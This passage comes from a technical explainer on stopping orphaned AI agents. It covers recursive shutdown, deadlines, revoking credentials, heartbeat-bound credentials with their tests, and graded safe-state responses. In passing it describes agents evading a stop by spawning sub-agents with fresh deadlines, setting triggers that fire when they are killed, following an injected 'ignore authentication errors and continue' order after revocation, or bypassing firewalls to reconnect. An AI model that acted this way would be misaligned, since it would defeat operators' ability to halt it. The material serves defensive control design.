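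### Recursive shutdown, time limits and caps

Recursive shutdown is meant to prevent orphans. Reid and colleagues also list two controls that limit the damage if orphans occur anyway: a maximum lifespan for each agent, and limits on how many sub-agents can run at once and how many resources they can use.

Recursive shutdown works only if the orchestrator can still send the shutdown signal, so it depends on how the operator stops the orchestrator. On Linux, an operator can send a program a termination request, which gives it time to clean up, or kill it immediately. By default, Kubernetes sends the request first and kills the program if it is still running after 30 seconds. An operator who believes that an orchestrator is spreading faulty code has good reason to skip those 30 seconds, but doing so prevents the recursive shutdown.

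In deeper hierarchies, the shutdown signal can also fail partway down. Suppose the orchestrator directs five team leaders, each with nine workers, which again makes 50 agents. If one leader has crashed, its nine workers never receive the signal, even if the orchestrator sent it correctly.

A time limit needs no signal, because each agent receives its deadline when it starts. If the limit is one hour and the agents started at evenly spread times, they have 30 minutes left on average when the orchestrator fails. At six commits an hour each, the 50 agents would make about 150 commits before the last one stopped. A ten-minute limit reduces this to about 25, but the orchestrator has to hand each agent's unfinished work to a new one every ten minutes.

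Something that will still be running after contact is lost has to enforce the deadline. Kubernetes has two similar-looking deadlines. One applies to a pod, a group of containers that run on one machine, and the kubelet on that machine enforces it. The other applies to a job, a record from which the control plane creates pods, and the control plane enforces it. The five agents on the unreachable machine would stop under a pod deadline but keep running under a job deadline.

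An orphaned agent that can start other agents could, in its 59th minute, start a sub-agent with a fresh one-hour limit. That sub-agent could do the same, so the work could continue indefinitely. To prevent this, the platform has to give each sub-agent a deadline no later than its parent's.

Caps limit what an orphan can do until it stops, but they don't stop it. At the rate in Deochake's experiment, 50 orphans would make about 140,000 tool calls in an hour. A platform-wide limit of five calls a second would hold them to 18,000. A cap on the number of agents also keeps orphans from multiplying. But orphans still count towards that cap, so a replacement orchestrator may be unable to start any agents until the old ones have expired.

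### Coordinated shutdown

Time limits and watchdogs end processes but don't affect queues or schedules. In *Safe AI Evaluation*, Lu (2026) describes a procedure that covers those too. Lu, who works at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, wrote it for test environments where evaluators may have deliberately relaxed some safeguards. Nearly every step would apply equally to agents in ordinary use, but the paper reports no trials of the design.

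From the beginning, the environment records what each agent starts, delegates or schedules, and which permissions it uses. When a stopping condition is met, a shutdown controller uses these records to cancel running and pending tasks, disable schedules and revoke access. It also disables saved instructions and configuration changes that could restart the work. The agents must not be able to alter the records or the controller. If the records are incomplete, the controller may have to stop unrelated work as well to be sure it has stopped everything it should.

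An independent verifier then checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access. Lu argues that such checks can be much easier than the agent's own task. A simple program can tell whether a process is running without understanding what the process is for. The verifier uses its own evidence and records anything it couldn't resolve. A clean result applies only to the conditions the verifier checked. In an emergency, the verifier runs its checks after the shutdown to avoid delaying it.

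Lu gives the example of a dead-man switch in reverse, where an agent, or a program it has set up, may have arranged for a task to start when the agent's regular signal stops. Killing the agent would start the task, so the shutdown controller has to disable it first. Similarly, if a service has to stay up, a trusted replacement must take over before the agent stops.

An automatic stop after lost contact can't follow that order, because the watchdog on each machine acts without checking any records. An operator can reduce the risk by preventing agents from creating such triggers, or by closing the gateway before the watchdogs act so that a triggered task can't reach anything outside. The records and the shutdown controller also have to be hosted separately from the orchestrator, so that they are still available when contact with it is lost.

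### Stopping the 50 agents

Suppose the orchestrator has been distributing faulty patches for 20 minutes when the operator kills it at 2 p.m. The link between the control plane and one of the ten machines is down. Each machine has a local watchdog that monitors the orchestrator's heartbeat.

By 30 seconds past two, the watchdogs have ended all 50 agent processes, including the five that the control plane can't reach. The kubelets then restart them, because the cluster's configuration still specifies 50 agents. If the harness waits for a heartbeat before acting, the restarted agents do nothing. If it starts a new 30-second countdown instead, each restart gives the agent another 30 seconds of work. Kubernetes lengthens the pause between restarts to a maximum of five minutes, so each agent would eventually work for 30 seconds in every five and a half minutes. Across 50 agents, that is equivalent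 to four or five working continuously without supervision.

The operator therefore sets the required number of agents to zero. Nine kubelets stop their agents, but the tenth will receive the change only when the link returns, so the operator also configures the repository to deny that machine access.

A dozen builds are still waiting in the pipeline. They run on the pipeline's own servers with its own permissions, so ending the agents did not affect them. The operator suspends deployment before cancelling the builds, because otherwise a build that finished during the cancelling could still go live.

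One agent had scheduled a job for 2 a.m. to retry some failed deployments. At 2:05 p.m., the job doesn't appear in any list of running processes. It will start about twelve hours later unless someone checks the schedules and cancels it, so the verifier has to look at pending work as well as active work.

The verifier can now confirm that 45 agents have stopped. It can't inspect the tenth machine, so it should report the five agents there as unconfirmed, even though the watchdog has probably stopped them. The operator can make sure they have stopped by switching the machine off through its management chip, if the chip is on a working network.

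Restarting the work is also risky because the faulty plan may still be in a shared task list or in the agents' saved memory, and a new orchestrator that reads it could resume it. Lu requires checking the configuration and reviewing any saved state before work resumes.

The 50 agents made about 100 commits during the 20 faulty minutes. Programmers can reverse the commits in the repository, but some of the patches have already gone live, and an attacker may have used the flaws in them. If the pipeline also published a software package, other companies may have installed it. The operator can withdraw the package and warn those companies, but they have to remove it themselves.

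## Can an agent's credentials expire when its controller falls silent?

An agent's credentials can expire when its controller falls silent if the services it uses check for a recent heartbeat from the controller. A service can refuse a credential without knowing where the agent is running, whereas ending the agent's process requires something to act on its machine. Deochake's heartbeat scheme is the most fully worked-out version for AI agents. With its recommended settings, an agent should lose access within about 41 seconds after its controller stops, while with ordinary tokens this can take an hour or more.

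### Why an ordinary token keeps working

Many online services give programs access through OAuth 2.0, a standard for granting limited permissions through tokens. An authorization server issues the token, and the service that holds the data or code accepts it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that works equally well for anyone who possesses it. As with a train ticket that has no name on it, the holder doesn't have to prove anything else.

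Jones and Hardt recommend that bearer tokens last an hour or less, to reduce the harm from a leaked token rather than to stop orphaned agents. GitHub, which hosts code repositories, issues one-hour tokens to automated apps, so a sub-agent that receives a new one just before its orchestrator dies can use it for almost the whole hour. Temporary credentials from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, last between 15 minutes and 36 hours, according to its guide *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials*. The default is 12 hours, so an orphaned agent could keep changing cloud resources overnight.

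### Revoking a token early

An operator who doesn't want to wait for tokens to expire can try to revoke them. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, explain that the result depends on the type of token. Some tokens are only references that the service must look up with the issuer at every use, so the issuer can cancel one by changing its own records. Self-contained tokens carry their permissions and expiry time inside them, so a service can check them without contacting the issuer, but then it has no way to detect that one has been cancelled. For these tokens, Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest either short lifetimes or an extra link between issuer and service, which they don't standardise.

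Self-contained tokens are attractive for other reasons. In April 2026 GitHub began moving its app tokens to a "stateless" format that stores data in the token, citing faster issuing under heavy load and better reliability (GitHub, 2026). A service doesn't have to look up a stateless token to read it, though it can still keep a list of cancelled ones.

Short-lived tokens work as a dead-man switch only if renewal depends on the controller. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), a proposal for agent credentials, favours an online validity check and also suggests five-minute tokens that agents must keep refreshing. But OAuth issuers often supply a refresh token, which its holder can exchange for new access tokens. A sub-agent with its own refresh token could keep renewing its access for days after its orchestrator failed.

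Revocation, like any kill switch, also depends on somebody sending a request and the request arriving. Under the OAuth standard, the request must contain the token and come from the client that obtained it. If the orchestrator obtained all 50 tokens, an operator who has just killed the orchestrator may not have them. If the revocation server replies that it is unavailable, the requester has to assume that the token still works. Even a successful revocation may take time to reach every server. The standard requires issuers to support revocation for refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens, so a fully compliant issuer can leave an agent's last access token valid until it expires.

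*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way to revoke tokens without having the token strings. A security tool would send the authorization server one request naming a user, and the server would revoke all of that user's tokens. The operator would not have to search for 50 strings, but if the agents had been working under a human's account, that person would be logged out too. The proposal is an internet draft that was due to expire on 29 August 2026 unless its author renewed it.

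AWS can block credentials it has already issued more easily because it checks their permissions at each use. An administrator can attach a rule to a role that denies everything, including requests made with credentials issued earlier. The rule may take a few minutes to take effect. It also cuts off every agent that shares the role, unless the administrator writes a narrower rule for one session.

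All these methods need a working link to some central authority. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), a design for approving agents' actions, acknowledges that valid tokens may become impossible to cancel if its central authority is down or compromised. A service can refuse requests whenever it can't get up-to-date revocation information. In *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a broker that carries out agents' requests does this for the most consequential actions, but a fault at the authority then blocks those actions for everyone.

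### A credential that needs a fresh heartbeat

Deochake's scheme requires no message at the moment of the stop. It uses digital signatures and hashes. A program with a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that anyone with the same data can recompute.

The orchestrator has a key pair for signing heartbeats, and each service stores the public key during set-up. The orchestrator also derives a separate key for each sub-agent from its own key. This derivation is one-way, so a sub-agent can't calculate the orchestrator's key from its own. The sub-agent's credential contains its identifier, its public key and a hash that combines the identifier with the orchestrator's public heartbeat key. The hash ties the credential to that orchestrator, so if the orchestrator stops, the sub-agent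 can't present another orchestrator's heartbeats instead.

The scheme divides time into numbered intervals, called epochs, which last 10 seconds by default. Any machine with a correct clock can calculate the current epoch number. In each epoch the orchestrator signs a hash of its public heartbeat key and the epoch number, and sends the result to its sub-agents. They all receive the same 168-byte message, so the orchestrator makes one signature per epoch whether it has 50 sub-agents or 10,000. By contrast, renewing 30-second tokens for 10,000 agents would take over 300 new tokens a second.

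When a sub-agent tries to push a commit, the repository server sends it a random number as a challenge. The sub-agent signs the challenge together with the epoch number and signature from its latest heartbeat, and returns the result with its credential. Because each challenge is new, replaying an earlier exchange fails.

The server first checks the token in the ordinary way, including the issuer's signature. Then it does the following:

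1. It works out the current epoch from its own clock and refuses a heartbeat that is more than three epochs old.
2. It checks the orchestrator's signature with the stored public key.
3. It recomputes the hash in the credential to confirm that the heartbeat comes from the right parent.
4. It checks the sub-agent's own signature on the challenge.

None of these steps involves contacting the orchestrator or the token issuer, so they still work when the connection to either is down. But a server that hadn't stored the public key before the failure refuses every agent.

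The procedure as printed leaves gaps for a programmer to fill. It checks only one parent's heartbeat. Suppose an orchestrator directs five team leaders with nine workers each. If the orchestrator dies, the leaders' programs may keep running and sending heartbeats, so the workers would still pass a check on their leader alone. Deochake states elsewhere that the number of signatures to check grows with the depth of the hierarchy, which implies that a server should check every ancestor.

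The printed steps also lack a check to reject heartbeats dated in the future, although the tested software had one. An orchestrator can announce a planned shutdown with a special heartbeat that carries the highest possible epoch number. Without the check, a server following the printed steps might treat that heartbeat as permanently fresh.

An orchestrator can also try to cut off one sub-agent by withholding heartbeats from it, but all its sub-agents use the same heartbeat, so any of the others could pass on a copy. One of Deochake's distribution methods has agents forward heartbeats to one another. To stop one misbehaving agent among cooperating agents, an operator would do better to have the services refuse that agent's identifier.

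### Where the 41 seconds come from

Let *W*ₘₐₓ be the maximum age at which a server still accepts a heartbeat, *D* the length of an epoch, and *ε* the largest difference between the orchestrator's clock and the server's. The zombie window *Z* satisfies

*Z* ≤ *W*ₘₐₓ + *D* + *ε*

Suppose the orchestrator stops at time *t*ᵣ, during epoch *n*. Its last heartbeat carries the number *n*, and a server accepts that heartbeat while the current epoch is at most *n* + *W*ₘₐₓ/*D*. By the server's clock, the last acceptable epoch ends *W*ₘₐₓ + *D* after epoch *n* began. Epoch *n* began no later than *t*ᵣ, so the server stops accepting the heartbeat at most *W*ₘₐₓ + *D* after *t*ᵣ. If the server's clock is slow by *ε*, it stops *ε* later in true time.

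With a maximum age of 30 seconds, an epoch of 10 seconds and a clock error of 1 second, the bound is 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds. Suppose the orchestrator sends a heartbeat at 2:00:00 p.m. and fails a moment later. The server accepts that heartbeat during the current epoch and the next three, until its clock shows 2:00:40. If the clock is one second slow, the true time is then 2:00:41. If the orchestrator had instead failed just before its next heartbeat, at nearly 2:00:10, the window would have lasted only about 31 seconds.

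At the assumed rate of one commit each every ten minutes, the 50 sub-agents would make three or four commits in 41 seconds, compared with 300 in an hour. At the pace of Deochake's test agents, about 0.8 tool calls a second per agent, 50 agents would make roughly 1,600 calls in 41 seconds. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) treats an agent's speed as a separate security parameter because the number of unauthorised actions depends on both how long the credential lasts and how fast the agent acts.

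*The Bureaucracy of Speed* therefore proposes credentials that allow a fixed number of operations before the agent must obtain a new grant. With a budget of ten calls each, the 50 agents could make no more than 500 calls after a revocation, however fast they worked. The paper reports no violation of such limits in 120 experimental runs. A budget alone would do little to stop slow agents, since one that made a call every hour could continue for about ten hours. A service could also set an expiry time and refuse the agent when it reached either limit.

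### What the tests found

With the default settings, Deochake measured a zombie window of 39.2 seconds against a bound of 40 seconds. The tests ran on one computer, so the clock term was negligible. With two-second epochs, the window was 7.8 seconds against a bound of 8. In a three-level hierarchy, the server refused a "grandchild" agent at 8.16 seconds, slightly past the 8-second bound. The most likely explanation is that the agent's last refused request came a little after the window closed, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

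These measurements confirm that the software follows the rule, but they are weaker evidence of the rule's value, because a server that refuses heartbeats after 40 seconds will produce windows of about 40 seconds. The headline claim of a 90-fold improvement comes mostly from dividing a 3,600-second token lifetime by 40 seconds. Compared with five-minute credentials, the improvement would be 7.5-fold.

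The experiments with working agents are closer to what an operator would face. Deochake killed the orchestrator of five workers that were making continuous tool calls. With heartbeat-bound credentials, the workers made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. With ordinary OAuth tokens, the same test produced the 175 calls in 44.7 seconds mentioned earlier, and those workers could have continued for nearly an hour. In both cases, the workers together made about four calls a second.

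Another test used prompt injection, which places hostile instructions in text that an agent reads. The instructions here were to ignore authentication errors and continue. With only application-level safeguards, the agent made 20 tool calls after revocation. With the heartbeat check, the model still tried to continue, but the service denied all ten attempts. This is good evidence for placing the check outside the agent, since the check worked even though the model followed the injected instructions.

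Deochake also killed the root of a four-level hierarchy of 49 agents, with three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers below it. The services refused all 48 remaining agents within 16 seconds, under the 20-second bound. The lower levels lost access at about the same time as the upper ones, so the tested software probably checked each agent's whole chain of ancestors. If each level had waited for the one above it to expire, the delays would have added up.

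In a test of credential theft, an attacker copied a sub-agent's private key and stored heartbeat. The attacker could act as that agent while the orchestrator ran, but lost access 13.2 seconds after the orchestrator stopped. The paper reports this as 295 times less exposure than a one-hour token allows, though 3,600 seconds divided by 13.2 is about 273.

The checks add little time. Five software tasks took 19,700 milliseconds in total with the scheme and 19,561 without it, an overhead of 0.71 per cent. Individual model calls took between 1.3 and 8.9 seconds, so the 139-millisecond difference could easily be chance. Timing the checks directly is more reliable and gives about 6.5 milliseconds per tool call. A faster implementation needed 0.26 milliseconds, and the time per check hardly changed between 10 and 10,000 agents.

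These results all come from small-scale tests. The agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model that was already old in 2026, and worked in a sandbox, a closed test environment. The benchmarks ran on a single Apple workstation and only simulated long-distance networks. Deochake, the paper's sole author, works for a security vendor and also set up the systems used for comparison.

Nobody appears to have published an independent replication. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) credits the scheme with limiting the zombie window "under its timing and key assumptions", and Zhu and Wang mention heartbeat-renewed credentials as a way to limit how long an agent keeps its authority after losing its controller. Neither paper repeats the tests. Readers can easily check the mathematical bound themselves, so replication matters most for the claims about overhead and false denials.

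### How many healthy agents would it lock out?

A false denial occurs when a service refuses an agent whose controller is still running. Deochake simulated 100 sub-agents over 100 epochs with different rates of heartbeat loss. When 10 per cent of heartbeats were lost, services refused 0.15 per cent of legitimate attempts.

The paper attributes the low rate to the tolerance of three epochs, which means an agent must miss four heartbeats in a row before a service refuses it. But if losses are independent, the chance of four straight misses at 10 per cent loss is 0.1⁴, or 0.01 per cent, and the reported rate is 15 times higher. At 5 per cent loss, services still refused 0.07 per cent of attempts, and four straight misses can't have caused those refusals because the longest run of misses in the whole simulation was three.

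A likely cause is the start of the simulation, when a sub-agent that hasn't yet received its first heartbeat has nothing to present. In that case, one lost heartbeat is enough for a refusal in the first epoch, two in the second and three in the third. Only from the fourth epoch does a refusal take four misses. If each sub-agent makes one attempt per epoch and *p* is the loss rate, the expected share of refusals over 100 epochs is

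(*p* + *p*² + *p*³ + 97*p*⁴)/100

This formula and the last two columns below are a reconstruction, not part of Deochake's paper.

| Heartbeats lost | Refusals reported by Deochake | Four straight misses only | Start-up included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | below 0.0001% | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.07% | 0.0006% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.15% | 0.01% | 0.12% |
| 20% | 0.39% | 0.16% | 0.40% |
| 30% | 1.24% | 0.81% | 1.20% |

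The remaining differences are small enough to be due to chance. At 10 per cent loss, for example, the reconstruction gives an average of 12 refusals in 10,000 attempts, while the paper's figure of 0.15 per cent corresponds to 15. With the tolerance reduced to a single epoch, the reconstruction gives a refusal rate of 1.09 per cent at the same loss, close to the 1.11 per cent Deochake reported. Confirming the reconstruction would require the simulation's code.

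If the explanation is right, the scheme is better than its published figures suggest. An orchestrator could give each sub-agent a first heartbeat along with its credential, which would eliminate the start-up refusals and bring the refusal rate at 10 per cent loss to about 0.01 per cent. A refused agent can also resume as soon as a new heartbeat arrives, if its process hasn't exited.

Outages that block many heartbeats at once remain the larger danger. With the default settings, 40 seconds without deliveries locks out a healthy group of agents. In Deochake's simulation of agents forwarding heartbeats to one another, services also refused about 11 per cent of the agents throughout when each agent forwarded to three others, because no heartbeat could reach their parts of the network. When each agent forwarded to five others, the refusals disappeared, even at 10 per cent loss.

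### What can lengthen the window

The bound assumes that only the orchestrator can sign heartbeats. A thief who copies its private heartbeat key can keep producing valid heartbeats after the operator kills the orchestrator. The sub-agents then keep their access until each service discards the stored public key. The operator has to contact the services to get the key discarded, which brings back the network dependence the scheme was meant to remove.

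Deochake assumes that the key is in a secure enclave, a protected part of the hardware that can sign with a key without releasing it. This makes the key much harder to copy, but doesn't necessarily prevent its misuse while the orchestrator is running. A compromised orchestrator could have the enclave sign heartbeats for the coming week. To prevent that, the enclave would have to check the date itself and reject heartbeats dated too far ahead.

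Signing ahead also has a legitimate use. An orchestrator that expects to be disconnected can issue heartbeats for future epochs, and services will accept each one during its epoch. Deochake presents a small reserve of these as a way to reduce false denials without weakening safety. But if the orchestrator has issued heartbeats for the next three epochs when it fails, the last one stays usable 30 seconds longer, and the bound rises from 41 to 71 seconds. With an hour's supply, the sub-agents could keep working slightly longer than they could with ordinary one-hour tokens. An operator can cancel the reserve by changing the heartbeat key, if the services are reachable. A grace period, which the paper also suggests, raises the bound by one epoch for each epoch of grace.

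The server measures a heartbeat's age by its own clock, so an error in that clock changes the length of the window. In Deochake's tests, a server clock that was 30 seconds slow stretched the window from 40 to 70 seconds. A fast clock shortens the window and can shut out healthy agents. Servers that synchronise their clocks over a network normally agree to within a tenth of a second. An ordinary quartz clock that isn't synchronised drifts by up to about 1.7 seconds a day, or more than 50 seconds in a month at that rate. Someone who can hold back the server's clock can keep the window open indefinitely. For isolated systems, Deochake tested a variant that counts heartbeats instead of reading a clock.

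Slow clocks can also cause false denials. A server whose clock is a tenth of a second behind enters each epoch a tenth of a second late, so a very prompt heartbeat will seem to come from a future epoch. With ten-second epochs, a server that refuses all such heartbeats, as the tested software did, could deny up to 1 per cent of attempts, far more than packet loss would cause. Agents could avoid this by keeping the previous heartbeat and presenting it if the server refuses the new one.

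The most practical weakness arises when a service never checks heartbeats. In Deochake's version for OAuth, the underlying token lasts a long time, for example 24 hours, because the heartbeat is supposed to determine when access ends. A service that checks only the token would accept an orphaned agent for up to a day, whereas the limit was an hour before the operator adopted the scheme. An operator should therefore issue the long tokens only for services that check heartbeats. Jones and Hardt recommend restricting each token to named services anyway, which would prevent an agent from using it elsewhere.

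The operator also can't add the heartbeat check to services that other companies run. For an outside repository, a gateway could hold the real token and forward a request only if the agent's heartbeat is recent. The agent would never have the token, so it couldn't bypass the gateway.

Some actions get through even when the credential check works correctly. Zhu and Wang point out that an agent may already have used a credential to prepare an operation that can be completed without it. A service may also store its approval of an agent. If it checks the heartbeat at login and then keeps the session open for an hour, the zombie window is an hour. The service therefore has to repeat the check for every action that matters.

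Losing its credentials doesn't end the agent's process either, so the operator still needs a way to stop it on its machine.

### Detection time comes first

The zombie window starts only when the orchestrator stops, but a misbehaving orchestrator does harm before then. Deochake gives total exposure as detection time plus the zombie window.

In the coding example, the orchestrator handed out faulty patches for 20 minutes before the operator killed it. With one-hour tokens, the total exposure could reach 80 minutes. With heartbeat-bound credentials, it would be at most 20 minutes and 41 seconds, about a quarter as long. Halving the 41-second window would save only about 20 seconds more. If the operator noticed the fault within one minute, the total would be 61 minutes with ordinary tokens and 1 minute 41 seconds with heartbeats, a 36-fold difference. The scheme is therefore most valuable to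 operators who detect faults quickly.

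## When is immediate termination the wrong response to lost contact?

Immediate termination is the wrong response when it leaves behind a situation more dangerous than a little more unsupervised work. Heartbeat-bound credentials, for example, shut an agent out about 40 seconds after its controller stops, whatever the agent is doing. This does little harm if the agent is summarising documents, but if it has moved half of a company's records, the interruption can close the business until somebody repairs the damage.

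A system is in a safe state when it can be left without causing further harm, and a stationary system may not be in one. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how societies halt dangerous technologies, describes the Lac-Mégantic disaster in Quebec. In July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope for the night. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. The running locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, following the railway's instructions. The air then leaked away, and the train rolled into the town and derailed. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

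The train had stopped, but it needed a running engine to stay in place. A similar check for an agent is to ask what would happen to the work it leaves behind if nobody looked at it over a weekend.

### Halfway through a database migration

Suppose an agent is moving an online shop's two million order records from an old database table to a new one. It has closed the shop to customers while it works. It moves 10,000 records at a time, and each of the 200 batches takes three seconds. The agent loses contact with its controller during batch 121.

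If the agent stops at once, no order is lost. The database treats each batch as a transaction, a group of changes that it applies completely or not at all, so it discards the unfinished batch. But 1.2 million orders are now in the new table and 800,000 in the old one. The shop's software can't work with both, so the shop stays closed.

Completing the current step takes at most three seconds and leaves the shop in almost the same position. It is hard to decide what counts as an indivisible step, because for the database it is one batch, but for the shop it is the whole move. Finishing the move would take another four minutes, and the agent would be rewriting the company's orders unsupervised during that time.

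Undoing the move would take six minutes, because the agent would have to move 120 batches back. This is slower than finishing, but it restores an arrangement that worked an hour ago, and it's the better choice if the operator shut down the controller for giving bad instructions. With credentials that lapse after 40 seconds, though, the agent could move back only about 13 batches. Some steps, such as sending an e-mail to every customer, can't be undone.

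The fourth option is to hand the work over to a small program on the database's own server, which could read the record of completed batches and move them back. It would need access to only those two tables, and it would contain no AI model and make no decisions. Somebody has to write and test the program before the migration begins. It must not start until the agent has lost its access, or the program and the agent could move records in opposite directions.

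The choice between finishing and stopping depends on why the controller went silent. Let *q* be the probability that somebody stopped it because its instructions were bad, *B* the loss from completing a bad step and *C* the loss from leaving the step half done. Finishing has the lower expected loss when

*qB* < *C*

For a single batch, the database makes *C* almost zero, so the agent may as well stop. For the whole move, suppose a night's closure costs $20,000 and repairing a bad migration costs $200,000. Finishing is then better than stopping only if *q* is below 10 per cent. The agent can't estimate *q*, because a crash and a deliberate kill look the same to it, so a person has to choose the response in advance. In this example the handover is best, because it avoids both the bad migration and most of the closure.

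A better-designed migration would avoid most of the problem. The agent could copy the records without deleting the originals, while the shop stays open and writes new orders to both tables. It would switch the shop to the new table only at the end, in one brief step. If the agent lost contact during the copying, it could stop immediately and the shop would keep using the old table.

### Perez's four paradigms

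Perez sorts stopping problems into four paradigms, and the escalator is the simplest. Anyone can see the danger and press the red button, and stopping is generally safe. But an abrupt stop can still throw riders off balance, so some escalators slow down gradually for ordinary stops.

In a process plant, such as a refinery, an abrupt stop can cause the accident it was meant to prevent. The running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive chemicals in balance, and cutting the power can lead to a runaway reaction or a release of toxic gas. Operators and automatic systems must therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order. Machinery standards similarly distinguish a category 0 stop, which removes power immediately, from a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power.

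A dead-man switch can respond to a lost signal by starting a sequenced stop instead of cutting the power. Perez notes that many plants have safety systems that drive the process towards a safe state if they lose power or a signal.

Stops on a railway also have to be coordinated, because a halted train affects the trains behind it. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required drivers to stop when their wheels set off a small warning charge on the rail, and to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal. By contrast, when someone uses a modern passenger alarm between stations, the train keeps going, and the driver decides whether to stop there or continue to the next platform, where people can get off safely.

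Perez's fourth paradigm is agentic AI, which can need a stop that is both sequenced and coordinated. The migration needs a sequenced stop, and the 50 coding agents need a coordinated one because their builds and scheduled jobs run on other systems. Unlike a train or a chemical reaction, an agent may also act against the stop. The extra time that makes a sequenced stop safe also gives a misbehaving agent more time to do harm.

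### Aircraft that lose their link

An uncrewed aircraft can't simply stop when it loses its radio link, because it would fall. It follows a lost-link procedure, a flight path that its operators program in advance. *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, a 2016 notice from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that some aircraft also begin broadcasting a special code, 7400, so that air traffic controllers recognise the situation. (FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link* (2016) also warned controllers that some aircraft would still send an older code.)

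Air traffic controllers have to keep other aircraft away from one that has lost its control link, so *Initial Assessment of LC2L Procedures*, a NASA paper, puts predictability first among the requirements for a lost-link procedure. After a simulation with controllers, FAA researchers suggested telling them about a lost link within two minutes. The researchers also suggested that the aircraft make no turn for at least four minutes after controllers receive its route.

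The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes a case in which the procedure failed. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B was patrolling near Nogales, Arizona, when its pilot's console froze. The pilot switched control to a second console without using the checklist. A lever there that had been adjusting the camera now controlled the engine's fuel valve, and its position cut off the fuel. The pilot saw that the aircraft wasn't holding its altitude but didn't know why. He decided to shut down the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would start its lost-link procedure, which was to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set course until contact returned.

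Without an engine, the aircraft could only glide. To save its battery, it had shut off its satellite link and the transponder that let air traffic controllers track it. Its automatic ignition couldn't work without the satellite system. By the time the crew tried to reconnect by radio, the aircraft was too low for the line-of-sight link. It crashed within 100 yards of a house, but nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) concludes that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly recognised the failure. Cutting the link prevented him from doing so, and the procedure he relied on needed a working engine.

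Under the procedure, even a healthy aircraft would fly a loop until contact returned, and if the fuel ran out first, it would crash somewhere along the route. A contractor had chosen the route using satellite pictures from a website, some of them one to three years old, and nobody used another method to check that it avoided populated areas. The NTSB recommended adding a safe zone for a crash landing. A later FAA instruction to controllers, also titled *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Lost Link*, lists planned termination points among the minimum contents of a lost-link procedure.

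One fault can also disable both the link and the planned response to losing it. In June 2015 a fuel leak started a fire on an MQ-1B Predator. U.S. Air Force investigators found that the fire damaged the data link, electrical system and flight controls and led to engine failure, so the aircraft couldn't fly its lost-link route.

### Spacecraft that lose their commands

Many spacecraft carry a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. If the timer runs out, the spacecraft starts trying to restore contact. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes this response at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which builds and operates planetary probes for NASA. Contact may have been lost because an antenna on Earth failed, the spacecraft is pointing the wrong way or somebody accidentally switched off its receiver. The laboratory's other fault responses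 eventually disable themselves to avoid running forever, but this one repeats until a command arrives.

For more general faults, spacecraft have a safe mode. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Fault Protection* (1995) requires a state that keeps the hardware safe and lets the spacecraft receive commands, typically for two weeks. The spacecraft ends its stored sequence of tasks and turns off equipment it doesn't need. If it can't protect the hardware, receive commands and send data simultaneously, it prioritizes them in that order, so it may stop sending data to keep receiving commands.

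The laboratory makes an exception for critical events such as entering orbit around a planet. If the engine stops during that manoeuvre, the spacecraft may fly past the planet and never get another chance, so the spacecraft completes the event first, even at some risk to itself. The engineers decide beforehand which events qualify.

Spacecraft designers also plan for permanent loss of contact. NASA's *Voyager 30 Year Plan* includes a stored set of instructions that would let the spacecraft continue operating if it could no longer receive commands. Operators can also cause the loss of contact by mistake. Digital Trends' *NASA accidentally loses contact with legendary Voyager 2* reported that in 2023 they mistakenly sent Voyager 2 a command that turned its antenna two degrees away from Earth, which cut off communication in both directions.

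### What software agents can borrow

Operators of software agents can likewise choose the response before contact is lost and tell the people it will affect. They can also adopt the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's rule that a false alarm must not endanger the spacecraft, which the laboratory relaxes only during critical events. A dead-man switch will sometimes trigger when nothing is wrong, so the response has to be one the operator can tolerate. The crash at Nogales is also a reason not to rely on anything that may already have failed. A rollback program on the database's own server still works if the network is down, but one on the controller's machine may be lost along with the controller.

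Continuing the mission is much harder to justify for an AI agent than for an aircraft or spacecraft. An aircraft has to keep flying because stopping would destroy it, whereas most software can sit idle without physical harm. Engineers normally write and check a spacecraft's instructions before sending them, but an agent often decides its next step as it goes. Spacecraft designers also mostly assume that silence means equipment has failed, and the laboratory's 1995 practice doesn't require automatic protection against sabotage or operator error. An agent's controller, however, may be silent because the operator shut it down for misbehaving.

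The search for a lost signal also needs limits. A spacecraft is meant to try every receiver it has, but an agent that tried every available route to its controller might bypass a firewall or reconnect to a controller that the operator had deliberately isolated. Ordinary code should do the searching, using only routes that the operator has approved.

### A graded response

A graded response for an agent is like a category 1 stop for a machine. Perez describes a similar arrangement in aviation. When US regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, their order immediately barred new flights but allowed aircraft already in the air to complete their "soonest planned landing".

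The times below are one possible design for agents that expect a heartbeat every 10 seconds. They count from the last heartbeat the agent received, so an agent can't gain time by responding slowly.

| Seconds of silence | Stage | What relies on the agent | What others can enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Start no new action | Nothing, if all its calls pass through a gateway | The gateway refuses new work |
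| 20–50 | Finish or undo the current step | Choosing correctly and doing the work properly | The database cancels any transaction still open at 50 seconds |
| 50–60 | Save state | A truthful account of what it was doing | The platform copies the logs and files itself |
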